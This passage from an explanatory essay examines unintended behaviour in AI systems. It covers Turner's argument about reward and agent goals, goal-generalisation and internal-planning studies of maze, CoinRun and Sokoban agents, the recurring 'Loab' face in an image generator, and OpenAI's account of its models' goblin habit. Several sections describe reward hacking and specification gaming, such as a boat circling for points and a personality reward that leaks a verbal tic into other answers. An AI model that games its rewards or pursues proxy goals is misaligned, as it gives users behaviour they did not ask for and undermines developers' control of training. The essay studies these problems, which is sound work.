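In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued that even if a trained agent pursues a goal, that goal needn't be reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He expects the kind of training used for CoinRun to produce agents that mainly care about something other than reward.

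Turner argues that when an agent gets a reward during training, the update strengthens whatever in the network led to the successful actions. His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the parts of its network that recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in. They don't automatically create a concept of the button, let alone a drive to have someone press it. For that to happen, thoughts about the button would already have to be guiding the robot's actions, so that the reward could strengthen them.

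Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects the agents that get the most. He replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that reach red objects. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people mostly care about other things. CoinRun fits this reply closely, because the coin, the end wall and running right all came with the reward.

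But CoinRun can't test the whole argument. The agent saw only the game's picture and couldn't observe its reward directly, so it never faced a choice between reward and something else. An example from Shah and colleagues comes closer, because the agent in it observed its rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner, although it could observe one penalty after another. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

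Turner's view predicts this, because the agent followed something that had come with reward and not the reward itself. But the agent may never have learned how to respond to a run of penalties, since a good partner had rarely led it into one. Stronger evidence would come from an agent that understood both options and had to choose between them. If it reliably gave up the task to get the reward, it would be a counterexample to Turner's view. The circling boat isn't a counterexample, because hitting targets and scoring points always went together.

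Turner later limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for many other algorithms. For example, game-playing programs like AlphaZero search through possible moves for those most likely to win. Turner also accepts that language models may differ from his robot, because they learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

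### Looking for goals in behaviour

One way to look for goals in an agent is to check whether its choices in new situations are consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. Twelve had one target throughout, and the other 96 went through a second stage of training, usually with a different target. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

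They tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B about 73 per cent of the time and A over C about 88 per cent. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases. Training had not required such consistency, because the reward never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

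After a second stage of training, agents also still favoured features of their first target, even when the second target didn't share them. An agent's present reward may therefore not be enough to explain what it pursues. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had followed colour, so which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

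Consistent choices don't prove that the network contains a goal. Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour by giving each colour and shape a value and adding up the values. A network could behave that way if each feature attracted the agent, without any planning or stored target.

### Looking for plans inside the network

To tell whether an agent plans, researchers have to look at its internal activity. The best evidence for a mesa-optimiser would be finding that its network represents possible futures and compares them. Changing one of those representations should change the agent's behaviour in the way the plan implies.

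jbkjr and Langosco looked inside a CoinRun agent and got unclear results. In ordinary levels, one internal feature seemed to detect coins. In levels with moved coins, several features responded to images containing coins, often together with saws or coloured ground. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had worked on the tools they used, pointed out that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game from the one in the test. That mismatch could explain part of the change.

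The evidence is better for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that seems to form plans internally and evaluate them. It appears to change a box's route when that route is blocked or conflicts with another plan. Some plans grow forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the marked squares, and the agent can form several at once. It also planned successfully in kinds of level it had not met in training. These examples come from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent plans in ordinary play.

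If that interpretation is right, reward alone can produce something close to a mesa-optimiser, and the planning is emergent in the same sense as the runners' jumps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the planning mechanism of a Sokoban network in more detail. That network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next and can keep working on a plan. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun network had no memory of this kind and would have had to plan afresh at every step, so the Sokoban results are weak evidence about what the CoinRun agent was doing.

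*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar approach to a language model navigating a grid. The researchers trained probes, small separate models that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the agent and its goal, as well as plans several steps long. The agent's actions broadly agreed with this information. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the agent relies on the map than moving the goal on the map and seeing the agent change direction.

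## Loab, the recurring face in an image generator, 2022

Researchers tested the CoinRun agent by moving the coin and counting the outcomes in thousands of levels, but nobody is known to have tested Loab in a similar way. Most of what we know about the face comes from one artist, Steph Maj Swanson, who described it in a Twitter thread in September 2022 under the name Supercomposite. Parts of that account have a fairly ordinary explanation, but others are hard to check because Swanson has never said publicly which software produced the pictures.

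### A logo, and then a face

Swanson found the face in April 2022 while testing negative prompt weights, which steer an image generator away from a description. According to PC Gamer's *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, the first prompt was "Brando::-1". The number after the colons is the weight, so Swanson was asking for a picture as different as possible from the actor Marlon Brando. The result looked like the logo of an imaginary company, with a city skyline and the words DIGITA PNTICS.

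Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be a picture of Brando, and typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". This time the generator returned several pictures, and Swanson saw the same woman in all of them. She looked older and devastated, with sharply outlined red triangles on her cheeks. One picture contained the word "Loab", which became her name, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Pioneer Behind Infamous ‘Loab’ Character Quits Industry* (2024).

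In *‘Haunted’ AI*, a University of Melbourne paper, Pfefferkorn and Sunde (2023) describe the first picture Swanson posted. It shows a figure with long dark hair, a reddened face and blacked-out eyes, in front of a blurred room with a floor lamp. They also see stubble on the lip and jaw and call the figure highly androgynous, so calling it a "woman" is partly Swanson's interpretation.

The second prompt negated a four-word description of the logo that left out its colours, layout and style of lettering. Even if the software could find a perfect opposite of those words, it might not be the opposite of the picture, so there was little reason to expect an image of Brando.

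### Breeding pictures from pictures

Some generators accept a picture as a prompt, alone or together with text. Swanson used no text and combined the first picture of Loab with a friend's generated picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, in the style of the film director Wes Anderson. The results were violent and bloody, and Swanson considered some too disturbing to post.

Swanson then mixed these results with other pictures, and mixed the new results again, a process the thread calls "cross-breeding". Loab appeared as a bee and as the video-game character Kirby. When Swanson added a text prompt for a Na'vi, one of the blue-skinned people in the film *Avatar*, the red cheeks turned blue. Swanson said almost all the resulting images contained a recognisable Loab. Sometimes the face disappeared for a few generations and then reappeared. Swanson called this "the spookiest" part, according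 to PetaPixel.

Swanson also told PC Gamer that most celebrities become more distorted when someone feeds their pictures back into the generator, whereas Loab stays much the same after several generations. In the thread, Swanson calls Loab "an emergent island in the latent space" and suggests that a statistical accident placed the face close to gory images there.

The first pictures of Loab came from text alone. Nearly all the later ones derived, directly or indirectly, from an earlier picture of her, so the face may have kept recurring for a different reason than it first appeared.

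### Steering away with two predictions

We don't know what the "-1" did inside Swanson's software, but a diffusion model can use a negative weight in at least two ways. One is classifier-free guidance, which combines two predictions of the noise. If e0 is the prediction without the prompt, ec is the prediction with it, and w is the weight, then:

combined prediction = e0 + w(ec − e0)

With a weight of −1, this becomes e0 − (ec − e0), or 2e0 − ec. In the earlier example, one number in the prediction was 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. The combined value is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as 0.5 is above it.

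The program repeats this calculation each time it removes some noise, and never searches for the picture farthest from Brando. It also starts from the prediction without a prompt, which favours ordinary pictures. The result should therefore be something like an ordinary picture pushed away from Brando.

Many tools handle negative prompts differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ReNeg*, describe the common practice of putting the negative prompt where the empty prompt would otherwise go. People mostly use this to improve pictures, by entering terms such as "low resolution" or "distorted". If en is the prediction for the negative prompt and γ is the strength of the guidance, the formula is:

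combined prediction = en + γ(ec − en)

If someone enters "Brando" as the negative prompt and leaves the main prompt empty, ec equals e0 and the formula simplifies to γe0 − (γ − 1)en. At a strength of 2 this is 2e0 − en, the same as a weight of −1 gave before. At a strength of 7 it is 7e0 − 6en, which corresponds to a weight of −6. With the numbers from the example, the combined value is then −1.6 instead of −0.1. Two people who negate the same word in different tools can therefore push away from it by very different amounts.

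The notation varies too. A prompting guide from the University of Illinois Springfield (2026) lists "--no trees" as the way to exclude trees in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Anyone repeating Swanson's experiment needs to know the wording of the prompt, the tool, its settings and how it processes the prompt.

### Steering away with a similarity score

The other method uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns both text and pictures into lists of numbers in a shared latent space, where a picture lies close to a text that describes it. Pfefferkorn and Sunde borrow a comparison from Aditya Ramesh, one of CLIP's creators, who likens the space to a globe on which both words and pictures have coordinates.

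In CLIP guidance, the program measures how similar the unfinished picture is to the prompt, works out which small changes would raise that similarity, and makes them while it removes the noise. With a negative weight, it makes changes that lower the similarity instead.

As a simplified example, suppose CLIP used only two numbers, and the text "Brando" had the coordinates (1, 0). An unfinished picture at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If the program changes the picture so that its coordinates become (0.28, 0.96), the similarity drops to 0.28. The lowest possible similarity is −1, at (−1, 0), although there may be no realistic picture with those coordinates.

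This is optimisation that happens while the program is making the picture. Unlike in Ho and colleagues' method, the new picture receives a score, although the score doesn't change the network's weights. But the score measures only how unlike the prompt the picture is, and has no term for faces or red cheeks.

Many different pictures can also have the same low similarity to a prompt. In two dimensions, only two directions are at right angles to (1, 0), but in three dimensions there is a circle of them, and CLIP uses hundreds of dimensions. Swanson suggested that Loab combines traits that are all equally far from something. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why those traits would appear together in one person, since traits at the same distance can lie in completely different directions.

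Either method might explain why Swanson got a portrait. A skyline logo is a flat graphic, full of lettering, that shows the outside of buildings, so a photograph of a person in a living room differs from it in nearly every respect. This is only a guess, and it would explain the kind of picture but not the particular face.

Dazed, a culture magazine, quotes Swanson as saying that a prompt for Brando means "optimising the image for maximum Brando-ness". Taken literally, that describes CLIP guidance. But it also loosely describes almost any text-to-image model, so we can't tell from it which method Swanson's software used.

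### Why the opposite of the opposite is not Brando

In the week of Swanson's thread, the journalist Max Read reported Matthew Skala's argument that only a few points in any space can be the farthest point from somewhere, so many starting points share the same farthest point.

Suppose a generator could make only five pictures, at positions 0, 4, 5, 6 and 20 on a line, and a negative prompt always returned the farthest picture.

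| Starting picture | Farthest from it | Farthest from that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

If Brando is at 5, his opposite is the picture at 20. The opposite of that is the picture at 0, so Swanson's second step would not lead back to Brando. Four of the five starting pictures lead to 20, and repeatedly negating the result will alternate between 0 and 20.

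The same thing happens on a globe. Every point has its own exact opposite, but if only national capitals count, several can share the same farthest point. Wellington is the farthest capital from London, Paris and Madrid. The farthest capital from Wellington is Madrid, so a traveller who starts in London and twice flies to the farthest capital ends up in Madrid. A generator is limited in a similar way, because most points in its latent space don't correspond to a realistic picture.

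The argument explains why two negations did not cancel out. If Loab is a shared endpoint, negative prompts unrelated to logos should often produce her too. Swanson's thread describes only one way to reach her from text, so we can't tell whether they do.

The argument assumes that a negative prompt leads to the farthest picture, or one near it, and how well that holds depends on the software. CLIP guidance with a strong negative weight might come close, but classifier-free guidance with a weight of −1 only takes steps of limited size. Any endpoint has to look like something, but Skala himself pointed out, as Read reports, that the argument doesn't explain why it should be Loab in particular, or why she is so unpleasant.

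Read suggests why the images might be unpleasant. If developers tune a generator to make attractive pictures, the pictures farthest from most prompts may be the ugly ones. That is plausible, but Swanson's first negative prompt produced a harmless logo, so negative weights didn't always produce unpleasant images, even in this short chain.

### The missing counts

If Swanson's account is right, Loab is a stable unintended output, one that nobody asked for but recurs across many samples or inputs. To establish that, we would need to know how many images were generated and how many showed her.

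Swanson claimed to have at least a thousand pictures that showed Loab's influence, but didn't say how many attempts it took to get them. A thousand out of 1,100 attempts would be remarkable, but a thousand out of 20,000 would be 5 per cent and might only mean that Swanson tried many times. A Twitter thread with a few dozen of the best pictures would look the same in both cases. Over a year later, Swanson told AFP that making AI images was addictive and it was hard to stop pressing the button, according to PetaPixel. That remark was about AI images in general, but it doesn't suggest a fixed number of trials.

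How often Loab recurs also depends on what counts as Loab. Swanson wrote that Loab's presence was undeniable even in pictures without the red cheeks or other important features. With a rule that loose, a viewer who expects to see Loab will find her more often. When Read looked through the thread, he found many unsettling pictures whose figures did not look much like Loab. He attributed at least some of the effect to pattern-matching and wishful thinking.

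None of this means that Swanson invented the pictures. People have accused her of engineering Loab, and she told AFP that she takes the accusation as a compliment because it means they were engaging with the work. But she presented the thread as a horror story as well as a discovery, and an artist has good reasons to pick the most striking results, so the thread is poor evidence of how often the face appears.

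### Crungus and other nonsense words

Crungus, another AI creature of 2022, is much easier to study than Loab. Pfefferkorn and Sunde trace it to the streamer Guy Kelly, who made it with the free image generator Craiyon before Loab became known. "Crungus" is a nonsense word, but people who typed it kept getting a similar-looking monster. Anyone could try the prompt without a negative weight or an input image.

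In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) suggests that the monster comes from the parts of the word. "Cr" also begins "crash" and "crumble", "ung" occurs in "fungus" and "dungeon", and "us" is a common ending in the Latin names of living things. The text encoder splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, and those pieces may carry associations.

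To test the idea, Fraser built 200 nonsense words from such sound clusters and generated 16 pictures for each with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model. He did the same with several groups of control words, which gave 5,664 pictures in total. For each picture, he found the most similar other picture in the collection, then calculated how often that match came from the same word.

| Type of word | Number of words | Closest match from the same word |
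|---|---|---|
| Sound clusters, such as "snudgeoid" | 200 | 37 per cent |
| Random but pronounceable, such as "diwoz" | 100 | 21 per cent |
| Unpronounceable, such as "nkblq" | 50 | 14 per cent |

The sound clusters helped, but the bottom row is more useful for judging Loab. If the words had no influence on the pictures, the closest match would come from the same word 15 times in 5,663, or about 0.3 per cent of the time. Even for strings of consonants, the rate was about 50 times that. Pictures that share a prompt tend to resemble each other, whether or not the prompt means anything to a person. Swanson's first batch of portraits all came from one prompt, so some resemblance was to be expected. But a closest match requires much less resemblance than the same recognisable woman appearing in every picture.

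Fraser reports that three of his words gave perfectly consistent pictures with no source in the training data. This is doubtful for "crashax", which produced off-road vehicles, and "broomix", which contains "broom". He had rejected "crashor" because it contains "crash", but so does "crashax". The third word, "snudgeoid", produced robots, perhaps because it resembles words like "android". Part of each word probably explains its pictures, but nothing in "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo" similarly explains Loab's face.

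### What an image prompt carries forward

Swanson's most striking claim is that Loab kept appearing as her image was repeatedly combined with others. The plain explanation is that Swanson kept including her in the inputs. As Read says, if you keep asking a program to combine a creepy-looking woman with other pictures, it isn't very surprising when parts of the woman persist.

Suppose the software represents each picture as a list of numbers and combines two pictures by averaging their lists. A cross between Loab and a beehive is half Loab. If Swanson crosses the result with a new picture, the next one is a quarter Loab, and after five crosses in all, each with a new picture, the result is only about 3 per cent Loab. But crossing two pictures that are each half Loab produces another that is half Loab, however many times this is repeated. How fast she should fade therefore depends on which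 pictures Swanson combined.

Loab could have reappeared for a similar reason. One later picture might keep the red cheeks, and another the long hair and dark eyes. Neither would look much like Loab, but a picture made by combining them may have enough of her features for a viewer to recognise her. Swanson did combine diluted pictures with each other, and said that Loab eventually returned.

The person who crosses the pictures also chooses which ones to use next. Suppose each cross gives four pictures, and each picture has a 30 per cent chance of showing a recognisable Loab. If the artist picks one at random every time, Loab is recognisable in all of the first five generations only about once in 400 attempts. If the artist picks a Loab whenever at least one of the four pictures shows her, the chance rises to 76 per cent per generation, and she appears in all five about a quarter of the time.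 We don't know how Swanson chose, but even a mild preference for pictures with Loab in them would have made her keep appearing for longer. That would be a form of selection by the artist, not by the training program.

This explanation doesn't account for the first batch of images, which came from text. It also doesn't explain why Loab's face would persist better than a celebrity's, as Swanson told PC Gamer it did. If that difference is real, the model may represent her face in an unusually stable way.

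One simpler possibility is that viewers accept a wider range of faces as Loab's because she has no original outside the pictures. People know exactly what a famous actor looks like, so they notice a small change in his nose or jaw. Loab's main features, red triangles and dark eye sockets, are also bold and simple, so they can survive distortions that would make a more ordinary face unrecognisable.

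An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would start with the first picture of Loab and, say, 20 other generated portraits, some with equally bold features. They would cross each portrait with the same set of unrelated pictures for five generations, using the same random seeds and a program that picks the parents at random. Face-recognition software, or people who had never heard of Loab, would then judge how much of each face was left. If Loab lasted longer than the other portraits, that would support Swanson's claim. If they all faded at about the same rate, the image prompts would be enough to explain her persistence.

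### Why the pictures turned violent

The violent imagery mostly began when Swanson combined the Loab images with other images. Read finds the first portraits only slightly creepy, as generated faces often are. Swanson thought Loab lay near gory images in the model's latent space.

That may well be correct. Similar pictures lie close together in a latent space, so the claim means only that the model represents this face much as it represents pictures of horror. A distressed person with red marks on her skin and black holes for eyes has a lot in common with a still from a horror film. When the software combined such a face with an elaborate scene, it may have filled in the rest of the picture to match.

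Some people objected to presenting a woman with what looks like rosacea, a common skin condition, as a monster. Swanson replied that if a model connects her with violence, this reflects a social bias in the data. Researchers could test that by combining the tunnel of angels picture with sad faces that have clear skin, and with calm faces that have red cheeks. If red cheeks alone produced violent images, the bias would be in how the model represents skin. The tunnel picture also needs checking, because it was an input to the first gory results and might have produced unpleasant images with other faces too.

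### Looking for Loab in other models

Swanson gave journalists different reasons for not naming the software. PC Gamer agreed to keep the name secret because so many of the pictures were gory. According to PetaPixel, Swanson did not want to seem to be advertising an app, or to shift attention from the art to the company. Both reasons could be true, but without the name, nobody else can be sure they are running the original prompts on the original model.

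In *DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo :: -1*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user describes trying Swanson's second prompt on a web page for Stable Diffusion. Loab did not appear, and the user concluded that Swanson's account was highly suspect. But the page did not apply the "::-1" and drew the skyline logo that the words described, so the test provides almost no evidence about Loab.

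Another person in the discussion says that Swanson used Midjourney, and someone else insists that Swanson made the whole story up, but neither gives any evidence.

In VICE's *Why Does This Horrifying Woman Keep Appearing in AI-Generated Images?*, Swanson declined to "confirm or deny" which model she used but said she could confirm that Loab exists in more than one. She was more cautious with PC Gamer, saying that she hadn't experimented extensively but that the pattern seemed to hold for several systems. She guessed that the systems might share CLIP or a training dataset.

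The guess is reasonable. Li and colleagues trained a negative prompt, made of numbers instead of words, to improve pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also worked in other image and video models that used the same text encoder. Since that effect carried over between models, an odd effect of a negative prompt might too.

However, the example in Swanson's thread is weaker than the claim. Swanson used a version of Stable Diffusion that produces variations on an input picture, and found that it reproduced Loab very consistently. But someone has to supply a picture of her first, so the test shows that a second model can copy her features, not that it would produce her unprompted. Stronger evidence would be a different model returning the same face from a negative text prompt, and no such result is known.

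The nearest published test comes from Fraser, who wanted to see what happens when Stable Diffusion 1.5 is steered away from Marilyn Monroe, and was not trying to reproduce Loab. In one condition he put opposite features, such as slicked black hair and harsh lighting, in the main prompt. In another he asked for a portrait of a woman and listed Monroe's features only in the negative prompt. In the last he did both. He generated ten pictures for each condition and measured how similar the faces were, using face-recognition software that gives 1 for identical faces and values near 0 for unrelated ones.

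| Where the descriptions went | Pictures with a detectable face | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite features in the main prompt | 9 of 10 | 0.245 |
| Monroe's features in the negative prompt | 7 of 10 | 0.071 |
| Both | 7 of 10 | 0.287 |

With the negative prompt alone, the faces had almost nothing in common, even though the main prompt always asked for a woman. So a negative prompt does not generally produce one recurring face. This is weak evidence against the idea that such prompts naturally produce Loab, but it doesn't rule that idea out, because Fraser used one model, one target and a long list of features, while Swanson's prompt was short and had no positive part.

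When Fraser combined the two prompts, many faces were distorted, with bone-like growths and impossible proportions. The main prompt included "skeletal features", which must have contributed, but that prompt alone produced fairly normal portraits. Although Fraser judged the distortion by eye, his results suggest that negative prompts can help produce disturbing faces in a model whose name and settings we know.

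While trying to produce Monroe's likeness from descriptions such as "platinum blonde" and "beauty mark", he also kept getting a different woman with some of the same features, though he doesn't say how often. Like Loab, she was not the face the user wanted, but the shared list of features makes her recurrence less surprising.

A convincing replication would need the model that Swanson used, or another from before September 2022. Swanson's thread drew nearly 80,000 likes, and newspapers and magazines around the world printed the pictures. The training data for later models may include pictures of Loab captioned with her name, just as it includes pictures of Monroe. If a newer generator draws her when someone types "Loab", it may have learned her from the internet. Swanson predicted this in 2022.

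As a quick first test, a researcher with access to the model that produced Loab could run "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1" with 100 random seeds, then run 100 unrelated negative prompts, and count the matching faces in each set. If Loab appeared only with the first prompt, she would be a quirk of those words. If she also appeared with many of the others, that would support the idea that different negative prompts share an endpoint.

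### A haunting or a limitation

VICE concludes that the models are so complex that it is practically impossible to know exactly what is going on. That is probably true of a complete explanation, but we don't need one to find out whether the face recurs. Sims learned why his creatures fell over by changing how he scored them, without tracing every signal in their networks. Not knowing which software was used prevents a similar test of Loab more than the model's complexity does.

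Mhairi Aitken, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, didn't find the pictures creepy and thought they showed the limitations of image generators. She was more concerned that something so boring had turned into an urban legend, and that people might take it seriously. Swanson has also said that Loab isn't really haunted. But Aitken's explanation leaves open whether the model had an unusual link between a negative prompt and one face, or whether an artist preserved an ordinary chance result through hundreds of crosses.

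Pfefferkorn and Sunde are more interested in why the story spread. They use the term "imagined affordances" for abilities that people project onto a technology, and compare Loab with the spirit photographs of the 1860s. William Mumler, an American photographer, claimed that he could photograph spirits of the dead, and many people who had lost relatives in the Civil War wanted to believe him. A camera seemed objective, which made the ghosts more convincing. Similarly, the technical language of latent space can make Loab sound like something that already existed before anyone found her.

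They add that commentators quickly interpreted the figure as a frightening older woman and a bad mother, although the pictures would also fit someone grieving for a child. This interpretation helps explain why so many viewers were sure they had seen the same woman again, even in pictures where her defining features had disappeared, but it doesn't explain how the software made the face.

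## The goblins in OpenAI's language models, 2025 to 2026

Like Loab, the goblins in OpenAI's language models kept appearing although nobody had asked for them. ChatGPT users collected examples such as "ovens are filthy little goblins", which appears in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI, which could search its own training records, traced the goblins to a reward, whereas we know of no reward that selected Loab.

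Almost everything we know about the cause comes from OpenAI's own account, published on 29 April 2026. Outsiders have little to compare it with. In his course slides, Lambert (2026) describes the training of a model's character as "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026".

### First signs after GPT-5.1

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

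A rise of 175 per cent means 2.75 times as many, for example 11 mentions in 10,000 answers instead of 4. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so we can't tell how common the words were, but it did not find the level alarming at the time.

No test score fell and no training measurement jumped. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people noticed the habit only because it involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. A small change in how a model formats its answers, or in how often it uses a tool, would be much harder to spot. The essay adds that hidden effects of this kind are probably much more common than visible ones, which is plausible, but it gives no count to support the claim.

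ChatGPT had earlier overused less conspicuous words, including "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on these words. Neither the design of the models nor their training data explains the overuse, but it is consistent with an origin in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kind of answers people prefer. For the goblins, OpenAI could examine the rewards directly.

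### The "Nerdy" personality

Goblins became even more common with GPT-5.4. *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a forum post by pants2 that OpenAI links to, reported three goblins in four messages, including one in the warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI looked again and found that the mentions clustered among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Each personality used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published do not mention creatures.

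Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as all other responses, whatever the totals were. For example, if 10,000 responses contained 300 mentions, the 250 Nerdy responses would contain 200, or 0.8 each, and the other 9,750 would contain 100, or about 0.0103 each.

That ratio doesn't show that a reward was responsible. The prompt asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. It is more useful to compare two models under the same personality. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives these figures from OpenAI's chart:

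| Personality | Change in goblin mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881 per cent |
| Quirky | +737 per cent |
| Friendly | +265 per cent |
| Default | +64 per cent |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

Mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt rose to about 40 times their earlier level. If the prompt and its users stayed roughly the same, they can't explain a rise that large, so something in the model must have changed.

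### What the audit compared

When a developer trains a language model with rewards, each word or piece of a word the model writes is an action, and the reward is a score for the answer. OpenAI had designed one reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style.

To check the rewards, the company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during training, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. If answers with these words had an average reward of 0.74 and those without had 0.70, the words would have an uplift of 0.04. The Nerdy reward stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

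OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward had neither favoured nor penalised creatures and each dataset were like a coin toss, 16 or more positives out of 21 would turn up about once in 75 tries. With more datasets, 76.2 per cent would be even less likely by chance. We also don't know how large the uplift was, but as in CoinRun, a small advantage may have been enough.

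A weakness of the comparison is that answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have been for the playfulness rather than the goblins. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reports no such test. Either way, training would have reinforced the goblins along with the rest of the answer.

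It is also unclear who or what gave the scores. Mother Jones attributes them to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not. Before that account appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander had guessed that a couple of human raters "must have been really into" goblin imagery, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. He was right to suspect the reward, but OpenAI has not confirmed his guess about the raters.

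### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt. To find out whether the style was carrying over, the company tracked how often creature words appeared during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

The same proportional increase can mean very different absolute increases. Suppose the rate rises from 20 to 60 mentions per 1,000 answers with the prompt, and from 1 to 3 without it. Both rates have tripled, but the first has risen by 40 mentions per 1,000 answers and the second by 2.

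Transfer of this kind is not surprising, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt changes those weights, so it can also affect answers to other prompts.

In the released models, though, the Nerdy rate rose about 40-fold and the default rate only 1.6-fold, while two personalities used the word less. One comparison follows a model through training and the other covers real conversations with two finished models, so they needn't agree. But OpenAI doesn't explain the gap, and the declines show that the habit did not carry over to every style.

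The wording of a training prompt may affect how much of the trained behaviour carries over. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that instructing a model to misbehave during training leads to better behaviour in later tests. In experiments on flattery, the added instructions included "Behave as if the above solution is correct." By the same logic, a Nerdy prompt that openly asked for goblins might have kept more of them within that personality, though nobody seems to have tried it.

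OpenAI describes a second route, through the training data for later models:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
2. The model therefore writes "goblin" more often during training.
3. OpenAI reuses some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
4. The model trained on those examples uses the word more readily still.

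Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose a developer collects 900 ordinary answers, with 3 goblin mentions per 1,000, and 100 Nerdy answers, with 60 per 1,000. The collection contains 2.7 + 6 = 8.7 mentions in 1,000 answers. If the next model learns to imitate all of them without seeing the Nerdy prompt, its rate in ordinary answers moves from 3 towards 8.7 per 1,000. Imitation alone can cause this increase, without any reward for mentioning goblins at this step. OpenAI does not say whether it removed personality prompts from the reused answers.

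*the goblins are the paperclips* calls the case specification gaming with leakage between training conditions, and points out that the leakage needs only rewards and shared weights, not an agent that plans. That fits OpenAI's account, which does not suggest that the model had a goal of mentioning goblins.

OpenAI measured some links in this chain and inferred others:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
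|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured answers with creature words | Audit of training answers | Measured |
| Creature words became more common with the Nerdy prompt | Counts during training | Measured |
| The reward caused that rise | The two results above | Inferred |
| The words also became more common without the prompt | Counts during training | Measured |
| Nerdy training caused the wider rise | Similar growth in both conditions | Inferred |
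| Examples for GPT-5.5's fine-tuning contained creature words | Search of the data, which found "many" | Measured, but without a published count |
| Those examples strengthened the habit | The proposed feedback loop | Inferred |

The inferences are reasonable, but two rates can rise together because something else in training raises both. To check, OpenAI could train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their ordinary answers. It could also train a second pair with the same rewards, but include goblins in the fine-tuning examples for only one of them. Such experiments are expensive with a large model, though a smaller one might be enough to show which route matters more.

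### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

In March 2026, after launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The drop is consistent with the earlier count, in which two-thirds of goblin mentions came from Nerdy responses. However, removing the personality's prompt did not change the model's weights.

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered the training data. In a post on X, the company says that the filter targeted data in which creatures appeared "in irrelevant contexts". Models still need to be able to mention creatures where they are relevant, such as when discussing a fairy tale. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

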